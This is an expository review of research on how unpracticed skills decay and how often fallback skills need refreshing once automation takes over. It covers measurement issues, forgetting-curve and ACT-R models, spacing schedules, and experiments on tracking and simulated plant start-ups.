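# How fast unused skills decay and how often fallback skills must be practiced

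## What skill retention is and how it is measured

Skill retention is how much of a trained skill a person still has after a period without using it. Skill decay is the loss over that period. Psychologists have studied both since the early 1900s, and much of the later research concerns soldiers and medical staff, who learn many procedures that they rarely carry out. Retention also matters for people whose work has been automated but who must do it themselves when the machine fails or someone switches it off. The skills they need then are fallback skills. As AI systems take over routine work, more skills become fallback skills, and the practical question is how often people must practice them to keep them usable.

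In March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, jamming and spoofing (false signals that make a receiver report a wrong position) at times cut about 1,000 ships off from GPS, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (2026). An officer who has relied on a screen for months may suddenly see it place the ship on dry land in Iran. The officer then has to work out the position from radar and visible landmarks, which a merchant captain in the same story called "20th-century instruments". A specialist in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* thinks a seasoned crew can use binoculars, match the shoreline and run the radar without GPS. He worries more about the false positions that all the other ships are broadcasting. But a crew with decades at sea may not have fixed a position by hand in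 years.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants. Designers automate what they can, which usually leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, especially the judgment of how large a correction to make and when. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after long enough at the monitor, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, who can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The operator also needs more skill at takeover than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong.

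Knowledge also fades without use, because people retrieve best what they retrieve often. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work is called deskilling, while failing to acquire it because the machine was already doing the work during training is called never-skilling. Bainbridge's remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators intervene least. How much practice is enough depends on how fast the skill decays.

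### Terms

Suppose a driver last changed a wheel in June and gets a flat tire in December. The retention interval, the time between the last practice and the test, is six months. Skill decay is any decline in how well the driver changes the wheel compared with June.

Procedural skill is knowing how to carry out a task, shown by doing it. Declarative knowledge is knowing facts or steps that one can state in words. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gives the example of a novice chef who has memorized every step of a difficult recipe but still can't cook it precisely in a hurry. Tatel defines procedural skill more narrowly than most, counting only skills that involve bodily movement. This definition includes rifle assembly and putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. It excludes much of the work people now hand to AI, such as drafting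 a contract or finding a bug, so decay rates for motor skills may not apply to that work.

Continuous tasks require uninterrupted control, like keeping a bicycle upright. Discrete tasks consist of separate steps, like changing a car wheel, where you loosen the nuts, jack up the car and swap the wheel. Tatel calls continuous tasks open-looped and discrete tasks closed-looped. A job aid is a checklist, label or manual used during a task, such as the jacking instructions inside the trunk lid.

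The criterion is the level of performance that counts as a pass, such as the maximum number of faults allowed on a driving test. Overlearning is practice that continues after the learner first meets the criterion, as when a pianist plays a piece without a mistake and then plays it twenty more times. Savings are how much less time, or how many fewer trials, a person needs to relearn something than to learn it the first time. For example, savings are large when someone who took a year to learn French at school relearns it in two weeks abroad. A refresher is a practice session after initial training, such as an office fire drill, and the drill interval is the scheduled time between refreshers.

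### Train, test, wait, retest

In the standard study of skill decay, researchers train people on a task, test them at the end of training, and test them again after a set interval without practice. The loss is the difference between the two scores. In 1958, for instance, Ammons and colleagues gave male undergraduates either 5 or 30 trials on a perceptual-motor task and retested them after intervals ranging from one minute to two years. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviewed dozens of experiments with roughly this design.

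Retention is hard to measure because a retest is also practice. In a tracking experiment that Melton published in 1964, people needed two or three retest trials to regain the skill they had lost. In a 1972 spaceflight simulation by Sitterley and Berge, which Gawron also describes, performance improved after one warm-up run and was back at proficiency after five. Suppose someone scored 90 at the end of training and 60, 75 and 85 on three retest trials. The loss is 30 points on the first trial, about 17 on the average of all three, and 5 on the last. Only the first trial measures retention, because the later ones include relearning.

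Tatel therefore used only the first retest trial from each study where the researchers had reported trials separately. Where they had published only averages, he had to use those, so his pooled results still include some relearning. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) shows, with 150 participants, that such choices bias estimates of decay.

The first trial after a break may overstate forgetting, because part of the loss may be lost warm-up. Catalano found in 1978 that error on a tracking task rose after just one minute of rest, and attributed the rise to lost warm-up. Hardly anyone forgets a skill in a minute. The distinction matters little for a fallback skill, because people have to use it in an emergency without a warm-up trial.

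A "trial" is also not a fixed amount of practice. In one trial of a tracking task, a person makes many small corrections to keep a pointer on a moving target. In one trial of a start-up procedure, they may perform each step only once. Tatel suggests that continuous tasks may look better retained than discrete ones partly because people relearn them *within* the first trial. This seems hard to rule out without scoring the opening seconds separately.

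Repeated retests also make decay hard to measure, because each test gives people practice. In 1905 Swift trained two people to juggle and then tested them once a month for five months, so he measured retention in people who were still juggling monthly. According to Tatel, a clean design needs three groups: one that returns only after the shorter interval, one only after the longer interval, and one after both. Grimsley ran something close to this in 1969, with intervals of four and six weeks. Gawron reports that people who returned at four weeks and again at six got more right at six weeks than people who stayed away the whole time. (Grimsley was comparing methods of retraining, so the four-week visit may have involved instruction as well as a test.) For anyone planning refreshers, this means a short test may provide some of the benefit of retraining.

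Outside the laboratory, people seldom go entirely without using a skill between training and testing. A doctor who learned to intubate during residency might need to intubate two patients in the following five years. In many studies, it is unclear how much of this occasional use participants had.

### Three ways to report the loss

To combine studies that score people in seconds, errors or points, researchers convert each loss into a standardized difference, written *d*:

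$$d = \frac{\text{mean at retest} - \text{mean at end of training}}{\text{standard deviation between people}}$$

A *d* of −1 means that average performance has dropped by one standard deviation. Other researchers report the pass rate, which is the share of trained people who still meet the criterion. Others again report relearning time, either directly or as savings:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{original practice} - \text{practice to relearn}}{\text{original practice}}$$

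These measures can give very different impressions of the same people. For example, suppose ten hypothetical operators learn a start-up procedure scored out of 100, with a pass mark of 80.

| | End of training | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | eight at 81, two at 96 | eight at 78, two at 93 |
| Mean | 84 | 81 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 6 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 20% |
| Practice runs needed to reach 80 | 10 | 1 (for the eight now below it) |

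The same loss of skill can look moderate, severe or negligible depending on how it is measured. Suppose every operator's score falls by three points. This is a *d* of −0.5, which looks moderate, and the average score is still a pass, but eight out of ten operators now fail. One practice run is enough for those eight to pass again, a savings of 90 percent, which makes the loss look negligible.

The effect size can also be very large when nobody falls below the pass mark. Suppose five operators finish training at 94 and five at 98, so the mean is 96 and the standard deviation is 2. If each loses six points, *d* is −3, but all ten still pass because they started far enough above the pass mark. Overlearning is one way to build that margin.

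For a fallback skill, the pass rate is probably the most useful of these figures, although it depends on how strict the passing standard is. Tatel cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5 percent of medical students passed an assessment of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

The standardized difference depends on the spread between people's scores as much as on the loss. If instructors train everyone to the same level, there is no spread at the end of training, and the analyst has to use the spread at the retest instead. The formula matters too. In Tatel's simulations, where people's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.8, the average loss was 1.07 standard deviations with the formula for two separate groups and 2.59 with the formula for paired scores. A more intuitive unit is the time it takes people to lose half of what they gained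 in training. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, puts this at about 6.5 months for accuracy.

Measured retention also depends on whether the test scores speed or accuracy. People can trade one for the other, so someone who is slower after a break may have lost skill or may just be taking more care. The same person also performs differently when told to work "as fast as you can" than when told to "avoid mistakes." Tatel therefore analyzed speed and accuracy separately.

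### Loss, relearning and available time

Skill retention involves three separate questions: how much skill people lose, how quickly they get it back, and whether they will have time to get it back when the machine fails. It's easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

Relearning is usually fast. Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He and the other early experimenters found that their first attempts after a long break were poor, but that they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Gardlin and Sitterley, reviewing the research in 1972, concluded that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of trials. In a 1971 study of pilots that Gawron summarizes, commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half of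 flying to regain proficiency, and private pilots needed 50 minutes of instruction and two and a half hours of flying. Pilots can easily do this much retraining before a flight, but a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected has no time for it.

The same savings can be very useful or useless, depending on whether there is time to relearn. In March 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of servers and PCs at the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro. The attack affected all 35,000 employees and cost the company nearly $71 million, according to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (2019). Staff worked by hand for weeks, using manuals from filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees. The work was slow and expensive, but people could relearn on the job. The officer in the Strait of Hormuz may not have that chance. The strait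 is 21 miles across at its narrowest, and 130 to 150 vessels pass through on an average day, according to Scientific American. With that much traffic, the officer may have only minutes to act, so performance on the first trial is what matters.

Bainbridge similarly sorted failures by how quickly someone must respond. If a failure develops within seconds, protection has to be automatic because no human can respond fast enough. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. For failures between these two cases, an operator may be able to "buy time" with overlearned responses, which require frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

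Even people who have retained a skill perfectly need time to assess the situation before they use it. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine without warning does not have that time. People in a retention study typically know which task they are about to perform and that nothing else has gone wrong, so even their first-trial scores are probably somewhat better than they would be in a real takeover.

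## Theories of forgetting and what they predict about practice intervals

Psychologists explain forgetting in two main ways. Practice may leave a trace in memory that fades unless the person uses it, or the trace may survive but become harder to recall because of similar things learned later. ATD (2016), a trade association for trainers, calls these decay and interference. "Fading" is a clearer name for the first, since either one could cause skill decay.

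Decay and interference theories make different predictions about a hospital pharmacist who used to calculate doses by hand and now checks doses proposed by software. If her skill decays with time, all that matters is how long ago she last calculated by hand, so a year of checking weakens it as much as a year of parental leave. If the loss comes from interference, the year of leave does little harm. The year of checking may do a lot, because the software rounds differently or takes the steps in another order, and the new habit comes to mind first when the software fails. Interference theory therefore predicts that workers lose more skill doing a closely related task than they would on leave. Unrelated work, such as managing staff rosters, should do about as little harm as leave.

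*Architectural Explorations for Modeling Procedural Skill Decay* (Chong, 2004) adds a third possible cause, the loss of the cues that trigger a skill. Many computer models of the mind represent a skill as a set of if-then rules, and a rule runs only when its conditions are present in working memory. The pharmacist may still have every rule she needs but fail to start because the paper chart that used to prompt her is gone. A drill in the real setting, or a label on the cabinet, might then help more than extra repetitions. These causes are hard to separate outside a laboratory because time passes, new work piles up and the surroundings change at the same time. Most of the mathematical theories include only time and practice.

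### Two curves that agree for a month

Two formulas for forgetting are common. In the exponential curve,

$$R(t) = A e^{-\lambda t},$$

and in the power curve,

$$R(t) = A(1 + kt)^{-r}.$$

Here $R(t)$ is the share of the skill left after $t$ days without practice, $A$ is the share at the end of training, $\lambda$ and $r$ set how steep the loss is, and $k$ sets the time scale. On the exponential curve, people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill every month, while on the power curve that fraction shrinks over time.

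If a group drops from 100 percent to 80 percent in 30 days, $\lambda$ is 0.0074. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) fitted a power curve with $k = 0.011$ to people's memory for trivia. With that $k$, the same drop gives an $r$ of 0.78. These two curves stay within one percentage point of each other throughout the first month. The last column of the table shows a power curve with $k = 1$ that also passes through 80 percent on day 30.

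| Days without practice | Exponential | Power, k = 0.011 | Power, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 94% | 87% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90 | 51% | 58% | 75% |
| 180 | 26% | 43% | 71% |
| 365 | 7% | 28% | 68% |

A training manager who tests people at the end of the course and again after a month therefore knows almost nothing about how well they will perform after a year. An extra test at one week would distinguish the third curve from the others, but only a test after a longer wait would distinguish the first two. Memory researchers mostly favor power curves. *Improving Predictive Accuracy of Models of Learning and Retention* (Collins, Sense and colleagues, 2020) lists three robust effects in human learning: the power law of decay, the power law of learning, and the benefit of spacing practice out.

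### Adding up traces: ACT-R

A forgetting curve describes what happens after one bout of practice. Planning refreshers also requires knowing how later sessions change the curve. ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human thought, accounts for this by keeping a record of each practice session. *Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models*, by Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues, describes the version that the psychologists Philip Pavlik and John Anderson developed.

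Each practice leaves its own trace, and each trace weakens as a power of its age. The activation of the memory, meaning how readily it comes to mind, depends on the sum of the traces:

$$a_n = B + \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, t_k^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

In this equation $n$ is the number of practices so far, $t_k$ is the time since practice $k$, $\delta_k$ is the decay rate of its trace, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is larger if the person had to work for the answer. $B$ collects fixed differences between people and between items. The chance of recall is then

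$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\tau - a_n)/s}},$$

where $\tau$ is the activation at which recall is a coin toss and $s$ sets how sharply the odds change around that point.

Suppose an engineer practiced restarting a pump by hand 100 days ago and again 4 days ago. With $\delta = 0.5$, weights of 1 and time in days (the model itself uses seconds), the old trace has a strength of 0.1 and the new one 0.5, for a total of 0.6. In another 96 days, their strengths will be 0.07 and 0.1, so the gap between them will have shrunk from 0.4 to about 0.03.

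With a single decay rate for every trace, this model gets one well-known fact wrong. People usually remember more from sessions spread over time than from the same sessions back to back, which is the spacing effect. Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, point out that ACT-R had no mechanism to produce it. If anything, spreading sessions out would hurt, since the early traces have longer to fade. Their repair was to let the decay rate of a new trace depend on how active the memory already is when practice happens:

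$$\delta_k = c\,e^{a_{k-1}} + \alpha$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The more a memory has faded before practice, the more slowly the new trace decays. In *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, Pavlik and Anderson fitted this version to data from people learning Japanese-English word pairs, where the relative benefit of spacing grew with more practice and with longer retention intervals. Older traces keep fading between sessions, so the best gap is greater than zero but limited.

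### The Predictive Performance Equation

Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, took parts of ACT-R and of an older formula and built a model for scheduling training, the Predictive Performance Equation. It needs only the dates of someone's practice and a record of how they did. As Collins and colleagues set it out, the core is

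$$M = N^{0.1} \times T^{-\delta}$$

$M$ is the strength of the memory and $N$ the number of practices. $T$ is the average age of those practices in seconds, weighted toward the recent ones: a practice of age $t$ gets a weight in proportion to $t^{-x}$. The decay rate depends on the lags, the gaps in seconds between one practice and the next:

$$\delta = b + m \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{\ln(\text{lag})}$$

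Longer lags make the fraction smaller, which slows the decay. A final step turns $M$ into a predicted score with the same S-shaped formula that ACT-R uses for recall.

To illustrate the effect of spacing, suppose two crews each have four training sessions on a manual start-up. One crew trains every second day for a week, and the other trains every 120 days, so its sessions span a year. The parameter values, chosen only for illustration, are $b = 0.02$, $m = 0.5$, $x = 0.6$, $\tau = 0.45$ and $s = 0.05$.

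| | Four sessions in a week | Four sessions over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1/ln(lag) | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| Decay rate δ | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Predicted score one day after the last session | 84% | 87% |
| Weighted average age of sessions, 180 days after the last | 183 days | 327 days |
| Predicted score 180 days after the last session | 33% | 64% |

The two crews would score almost the same on a test the day after training. Six months later, one crew scores almost twice as high as the other. If both crews are instead tested on the same date, 18 months after the first session, the one-week crew's score drops to about 23 percent.

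The table also shows that spacing has two opposing effects. The crew that trained over a year has a slower decay rate, but its sessions are older, and the result depends on how large $m$ is compared with $b$. With $m$ at zero and $b$ at 0.06, the order reverses, and the one-week crew scores 38 percent against the year-long crew's 31. How much spacing helps a given person on a given task therefore has to be estimated from data, because the equation itself doesn't prove that spacing helps.

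Collins and colleagues tested the equation's predictions on 61 people who learned 30 Japanese-English word pairs in three sessions over three weeks. The gap between the first and second sessions was 5 minutes, 7 days or 14 days. They fitted the equation to the first session and used it to predict results in the second. When they estimated each person's parameters from all 30 words together, typical errors in average scores were between 2 and 10 percentage points. Fitting each word separately gave errors of 11 to 25 points. Given one word a person would get right and one they would get wrong, the better version identified which was which 89 to 96 percent of the time.

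These predictions are good, but they are for word pairs over a period of weeks. In some conditions, both versions overestimated how well people would do on their first attempt in the third session, which is the attempt that matters for a fallback skill. *Comparing Model Variants Across Experimental and Naturalistic Data Sets* extends the testing to eight data sets, some from real life, and compares versions of the equation with one or both of the components meant to capture spacing. Even where the predictions are good, it would be unwise to treat a person's fitted $b$ as their rate of forgetting. *Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* examines how the parameters can move together, so that quite different values may fit the same scores.

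### How long a gap is best

The broadest evidence on spacing comes from *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, a 2006 review by Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues that covered 839 assessments of spaced practice from 317 experiments. Its main finding is that the longer people have to remember something, the longer the gap between study sessions should be.

The review also identified a flaw in some well-known studies in which researchers retrained people to a perfect score at each session. People forget more over a longer gap and need more trials to relearn the material, so the group with the longer gap gets more practice as well as more spacing, which confounds the two effects. Employers who retrain staff to a criterion also give them more practice after longer gaps, which makes the sessions longer.

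In their 2008 experiment, Cepeda and colleagues avoided the flaw by fixing the amount of review. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts over the internet (the European nation that eats the most spicy Mexican food is Norway). Each person reviewed the facts once, after a gap of anything from no time to 105 days, and took a final test 7 to 350 days after the review. The best gaps, estimated from smooth curves through the results, were these:

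| Days from review to test | Best gap before the review | Gap as share of the wait | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

Recall rose steeply as the gap grew toward its best length and then fell slowly, so reviewing too late reduced recall much less than reviewing too soon.

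That advice is useful for a student with an exam date, but nobody knows in advance when a machine will fail. Lindsey and colleagues note that a model can still be used to find the best schedule when the test date is random, with known odds. But the experiment tested people only once, at the end, and a power station may need its operator in the middle of the gap. A long first gap that improves performance a year later leaves the operator weakest just before the first refresher.

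### From trivia to skills

Practice intervals tuned on trivia questions may not suit skills such as landing a plane manually or diagnosing a faulty valve. People either remember a trivia answer or don't, but someone who has forgotten part of a procedure can slow down, guess from the controls in front of them, or skip a step without noticing.

Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, pooled 112 comparisons from 63 studies and found a standardized difference of 0.46 in favor of spaced practice. The benefit varied greatly with the kind of task. They had 95 students rate 28 tasks for complexity and for mental and physical demands, then grouped the tasks by those ratings. The benefit was 0.97 for simple physical tasks, 0.42 for mainly mental tasks of average complexity, 0.11 for complex physical tasks, and 0.07 for complex tasks that were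 both mental and physical. Most fallback skills that people worry about resemble the tasks in the last two groups.

Most of the "spacing" in the studies Donovan and Radosevich analyzed was a rest of seconds or minutes within a session. Only 3 of the 16 results on retention came from tests more than 24 hours after practice. Their meta-analysis therefore has little bearing on gaps of months, and it does not show that spacing is useless. The weakest studies also reported the largest effects. In their 2006 review, Cepeda and colleagues counted at least 55 eligible articles that Donovan and Radosevich had missed.

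The same review describes an earlier one by Moss (1996), which covered 120 articles. More than 80 percent of the studies of verbal learning and of motor skills favored longer gaps. Among studies of intellectual skills such as calculation, only a third did, and half found no effect. Newer work is more favorable to spacing. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit for mathematics, possibly smaller than in other fields, and *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) found a moderate one in classrooms. Mathematics is probably closer to fault diagnosis than trivia is. Trials of spaced resuscitation practice bear more directly on emergency skills, but the benefit can't be taken for granted, because massed and spaced practice did equally well in an Army experiment.

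### When a skill stops depending on recall

Tenison, Gluck and Anderson point out that models of this kind typically leave out changes in how people do a task as they learn it. For example, a learner driver recites "mirror, signal, maneuver" when changing lanes, but ten years later can change lanes while holding a conversation.

*An Integrated Theory For Improved Skill Acquisition And Retention* (Kim, Ritter and Koubek, 2013) divides skill learning into three stages and predicts that forgetting differs between them. In the first stage, people work from declarative knowledge, retrieving each step as a fact. In the second, they consolidate that knowledge, and the steps start to run as procedures. In the third, they tune the procedures through further practice. Declarative knowledge fades quickly and "catastrophically": a person who can't retrieve step four can't do it, and may be stuck there.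 A mixture of facts and procedures decays moderately, and a fully proceduralized skill decays least. The theory gives a reason to keep practicing after the first pass, when a skill still depends most on recall. It also suggests why a job aid such as a checklist helps beginners, who would otherwise have to retrieve the steps from memory.

Many emergency procedures are never learned beyond the first stage. For example, a technician who has run the manual restart three times in a classroom knows it mostly as a list of steps.

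*Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter, 2021) compared the theory and ACT-R with data from a spreadsheet task of 14 different steps. Thirty people did the task once a day for four days and then again after a break of 6, 12 or 18 days. They were slower after the break, but the slowdown was far less than ACT-R predicted. In a run where forgetting began only after the fourth session, the model needed about 1,600 seconds after a 12-day break, longer than the roughly 1,300 seconds of the first attempt. When the researchers let the model forget between the daily sessions as well, it was far slower on the second day than on the first.

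The model came closest to the human times when Tehranchi and colleagues slowed its clock outside the sessions by a factor of 25, so that a day away counted as about an hour. Even then the correlation was a middling 0.70. They suggest that one possible reason is that the model lacks interference. If similar activity causes much of the forgetting, an evening at home should cause less than the elapsed time suggests, and a day of supervising the same process through different software might cause more. The simulation also didn't pass through three distinct stages. It acquired its new rules on the first day, and after that it only got quicker at retrieving facts. The researchers suspect that people master different steps at different times, so the stages may describe single steps better than whole tasks.

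### Spacing the refreshers

A planner scheduling more than one refresher also has to decide whether the gaps between sessions should shrink, stay equal or grow. The models make conflicting predictions about which is best. Lindsey and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulations each of ACT-R and the Multiscale Context Model, in which people store a memory together with their surroundings and state of mind, and recall it better when those match. For three sessions and one final test, shrinking gaps almost always worked best in ACT-R, while equal or growing gaps mostly worked best in the Multiscale Context Model.

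Küpper-Tetzel, Kapler and Wiseheart (2014), in *Contracting, equal, and expanding learning schedules*, tested this with 210 people who learned 28 word pairs in three sessions. The gaps between sessions shrank (5 days, then 1), stayed equal (3 and 3) or grew (1, then 5). Shrinking gaps gave the best free recall 1 and 7 days after the last session, by 23 and 21 percent. After 35 days the equal and growing schedules tied, and people on them recalled 43 percent more than people on the shrinking one. Neither model had predicted that pattern. Each condition had only 15 to 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

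In all of these comparisons, the best schedule is the one that gives the highest score on one later day. A fallback skill needs to be good enough on every day, and growing gaps had an advantage here in the same experiment. At the start of the second and third sessions, before any new practice, people on the growing schedule remembered 89 percent of the pairs on average, against 83 percent with equal gaps and 81 percent with shrinking ones. They had practiced again early, when the memory was weakest. *Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice* (Pavlik and Anderson, 2008) also derives growing gaps from ACT-R when the goal is the most long-term gain per minute of practice, because each repetition makes an item more stable.

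The trace equation shows why the intervals between refreshers can lengthen. Suppose people take a refresher whenever the summed strength of the traces falls to 0.25, again with a decay rate of 0.5 and time in days. After one session, the strength reaches 0.25 on day 16. The second session adds a fresh trace to the old one, and the sum takes 57 days to fall to 0.25 again. The next two intervals are about 106 and 160 days. The old traces add up to 0.25 at every refresher, but they are older each time, and older traces fade more slowly. The day counts depend on the numbers chosen, but the intervals lengthen at any power-law decay rate. They would not lengthen if people lost skill at the same steady rate after every refresher. *Procedural skill retention and decay* fits a steady loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month to accuracy in pooled studies.

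Stage theory predicts the same schedule for a different reason. The first refreshers have to come before people forget the facts they still depend on, and the gaps can widen once the steps have become procedures. For a skill that must stay usable at all times, the theories therefore all imply closely spaced refreshers early and more widely spaced ones later, perhaps at two weeks, then two months, then longer.

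## Laboratory experiments on skills left unpracticed

The longest gaps in practice in this research come from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Swift's break from typing lasted two years, but L. B. Hill returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was about 80, and still relearned it faster than he had first learned it. A well-practiced skill can apparently remain easier to relearn for most of a lifetime, though each study tested only one person.

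Later experimenters trained whole groups and found that retention depends heavily on the kind of skill.

### Steering and step lists

Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people on a complex tracking task and studied retention over gaps of 1, 5, 9, 14 and 24 months. Gawron reports that they called retention "extremely great" and found a drop only after the fourteenth month. Retention depended on how well people performed at the end of training, and whether the training was formal or informal made no difference.

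In the same year, Adams and Hufford published an experiment on a bomb-toss maneuver, in which a pilot pulls up and releases the bomb while climbing. The maneuver combines continuous flight control with a procedure. *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals* (Schendel and Hagman, 1980) reports that after ten months without practice, trainees had lost 95 percent of their proficiency at the procedure but showed no loss in flight control. The comparison is unusually clean because the same people learned both parts and went the same time without practicing either.

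Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found a similar split in instrument flying after four months without practice. People who had received 5 training trials and people who had received 10 both lost more skill in procedures than in control, and emergency procedures were among those that faded most. The 10-trial group performed better after the break. It also needed more trials to regain its earlier level, but not more in proportion to its original training. The researchers concluded that forgotten cockpit procedures could make a pilot less safe after four months, while control skills held up.

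In Sitterley and Berge's spaceflight simulation, control skills declined only moderately during the first three months. Procedural skills had declined strongly after one month and dropped sharply again at four months.

Schendel and Hagman's definitions suggest why. Each step of a procedure is usually easy to carry out, but knowing which step comes next is hard. When steering, a pilot can continually see what to do next from how the aircraft moves. Even after ten months without flying, a pilot can still see the wings tilt and knows which way to push the stick. In a procedure, nothing may show that the fourth switch is still off. Tracking trials also include more practice, which may explain part of the difference.

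The pattern has exceptions, and people do not always forget a long procedure within weeks. In a 1978 experiment that Gawron describes, Johnson taught people a conveyor-painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings. Some of them trained only with pencil and paper. After 70 days their performance had not dropped significantly.

### Tracking after two, three and six months

*Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020) tested whether steering skill lasts as well as the 1962 results suggest. In this experiment at Delft University of Technology, participants used a sidestick to keep a simulated airliner's pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilted left or right) on a moving target. The simulated aircraft was flying close to a stall, which made it hard to control. The 38 participants, nearly all students, had never done such a task.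 Each did 100 training runs of 90 seconds over four days.

The researchers then split them into three groups matched on skill. One group returned only after six months, a second after three and six months, and a third after two, four and six months. The sessions before the six-month test had just five runs, to limit relearning.

At the end of training, the average error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 degrees in roll. At each group's first retest, it was 0.19 degrees higher in pitch and 0.58 degrees higher in roll, increases of 15 and 33 percent. People had lost about 5 percent of their improvement since their first run in pitch and 13 percent in roll. Pitch errors had leveled off earlier in training, so people had overlearned pitch control more, which may be why they retained it better.

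In the experiment by Wijlens and colleagues, the groups did about equally badly whether they first came back after two, three or six months. The researchers had expected skill to hold up at first and then fall faster and faster. They now infer that skill falls most in the first months and then levels off. That inference is weak, because a slow further decline could easily go undetected in groups of 12 or 13.

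The experiment was also meant to find the best interval between refreshers, but it did not identify one. At six months, the group with one earlier retest did worst, and people who had not come back before then did about as well as those who had come back twice, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The amount of practice needed to regain the skill is more useful for planning. After two months, five runs (seven and a half minutes of tracking) brought people back to their old level, but after three months five runs were not quite enough.

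Relearning was generally fast. People who first returned after six months removed about 23 percent of their remaining excess pitch error with each run, compared with 6 percent in training. In roll, they removed 7 percent with each run, compared with 5 percent in training.

### Restarting an automated plant

Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum have studied a situation much closer to Bainbridge's, in which an automated plant runs by itself nearly all the time but on rare occasions someone has to start it by hand. In their simulation, a student opens valves and switches on heaters in the right order and at the right moments to separate waste water into clean water and gas. The basic start-up has 13 steps and must be completed within three minutes. Every 50 seconds the student must also report the level of one tank.

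Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each. One used the basic sequence. Another added steps that depended on a temperature reading, and in the third, students had to carry out a second short sequence at the same time as the first. Everyone trained for two hours in the first week and took a test in the third. In the second week they had one of these refreshers, or none:

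- Practice: four start-ups with the manual at hand.
- Skill test: one start-up without help, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it.
- Symbolic rehearsal: exercises about the procedure, such as putting steps in order or finding errors in a sequence, without running the plant.

The table shows the mistakes students made on their first start-up in the third week, as a share of all possible mistakes. At the end of training, the group averages had been between 11 and 27 percent.

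| Refresher | Basic sequence | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, students with any refresher made fewer mistakes than those without, and practice was clearly the best. The skill test and symbolic rehearsal did about equally well. This surprised people who expected a "testing effect", the common finding that learners remember more after recalling material than after studying it again. Frank and Kluge suggest that the effect may be weaker for tasks that keep changing while people do them. The practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so practice may have worked better simply because there was more of it. Frank and Kluge think a skill test might be the most worthwhile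 refresher, since it takes less time.

The best refresher also depended on the task. When students had to run two sequences at once, the practice group produced an average of 294 liters of gas and the test group 159. Frank and Kluge think people can learn to divide their attention only by doing it. When the steps depended on a reading, the test group produced 160 liters and the symbolic rehearsal group less than one. The symbolic rehearsal group had practiced by ordering steps on a screen, which apparently did not prepare them to choose the right steps in a running plant.

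Even the students who practiced lost some of the skill. On the basic sequence, their output fell from 329 liters at its best in training to 207, although they had started the plant four times in the previous week. Without a refresher, output fell from 337 liters to 83. The students were beginners with two hours of training, but two weeks is also a very short gap for a fallback skill. A later review, summarized by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), found that even minor refreshers help people keep complex skills.

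In an emergency, people also have to perform under stress. For *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (2019), Kluge, Silbert and colleagues had 76 students perform the basic start-up. Half had a practice refresher after a week. Just before the test at two weeks, about half of each group did a mock job interview and counted backward in steps of 17 in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats. Stress did not significantly reduce gas output, but stressed students forgot more of the tank reports. The refresher improved both output and reporting but did not make students less sensitive to stress. Every student who had the refresher and no stress made all three reports.

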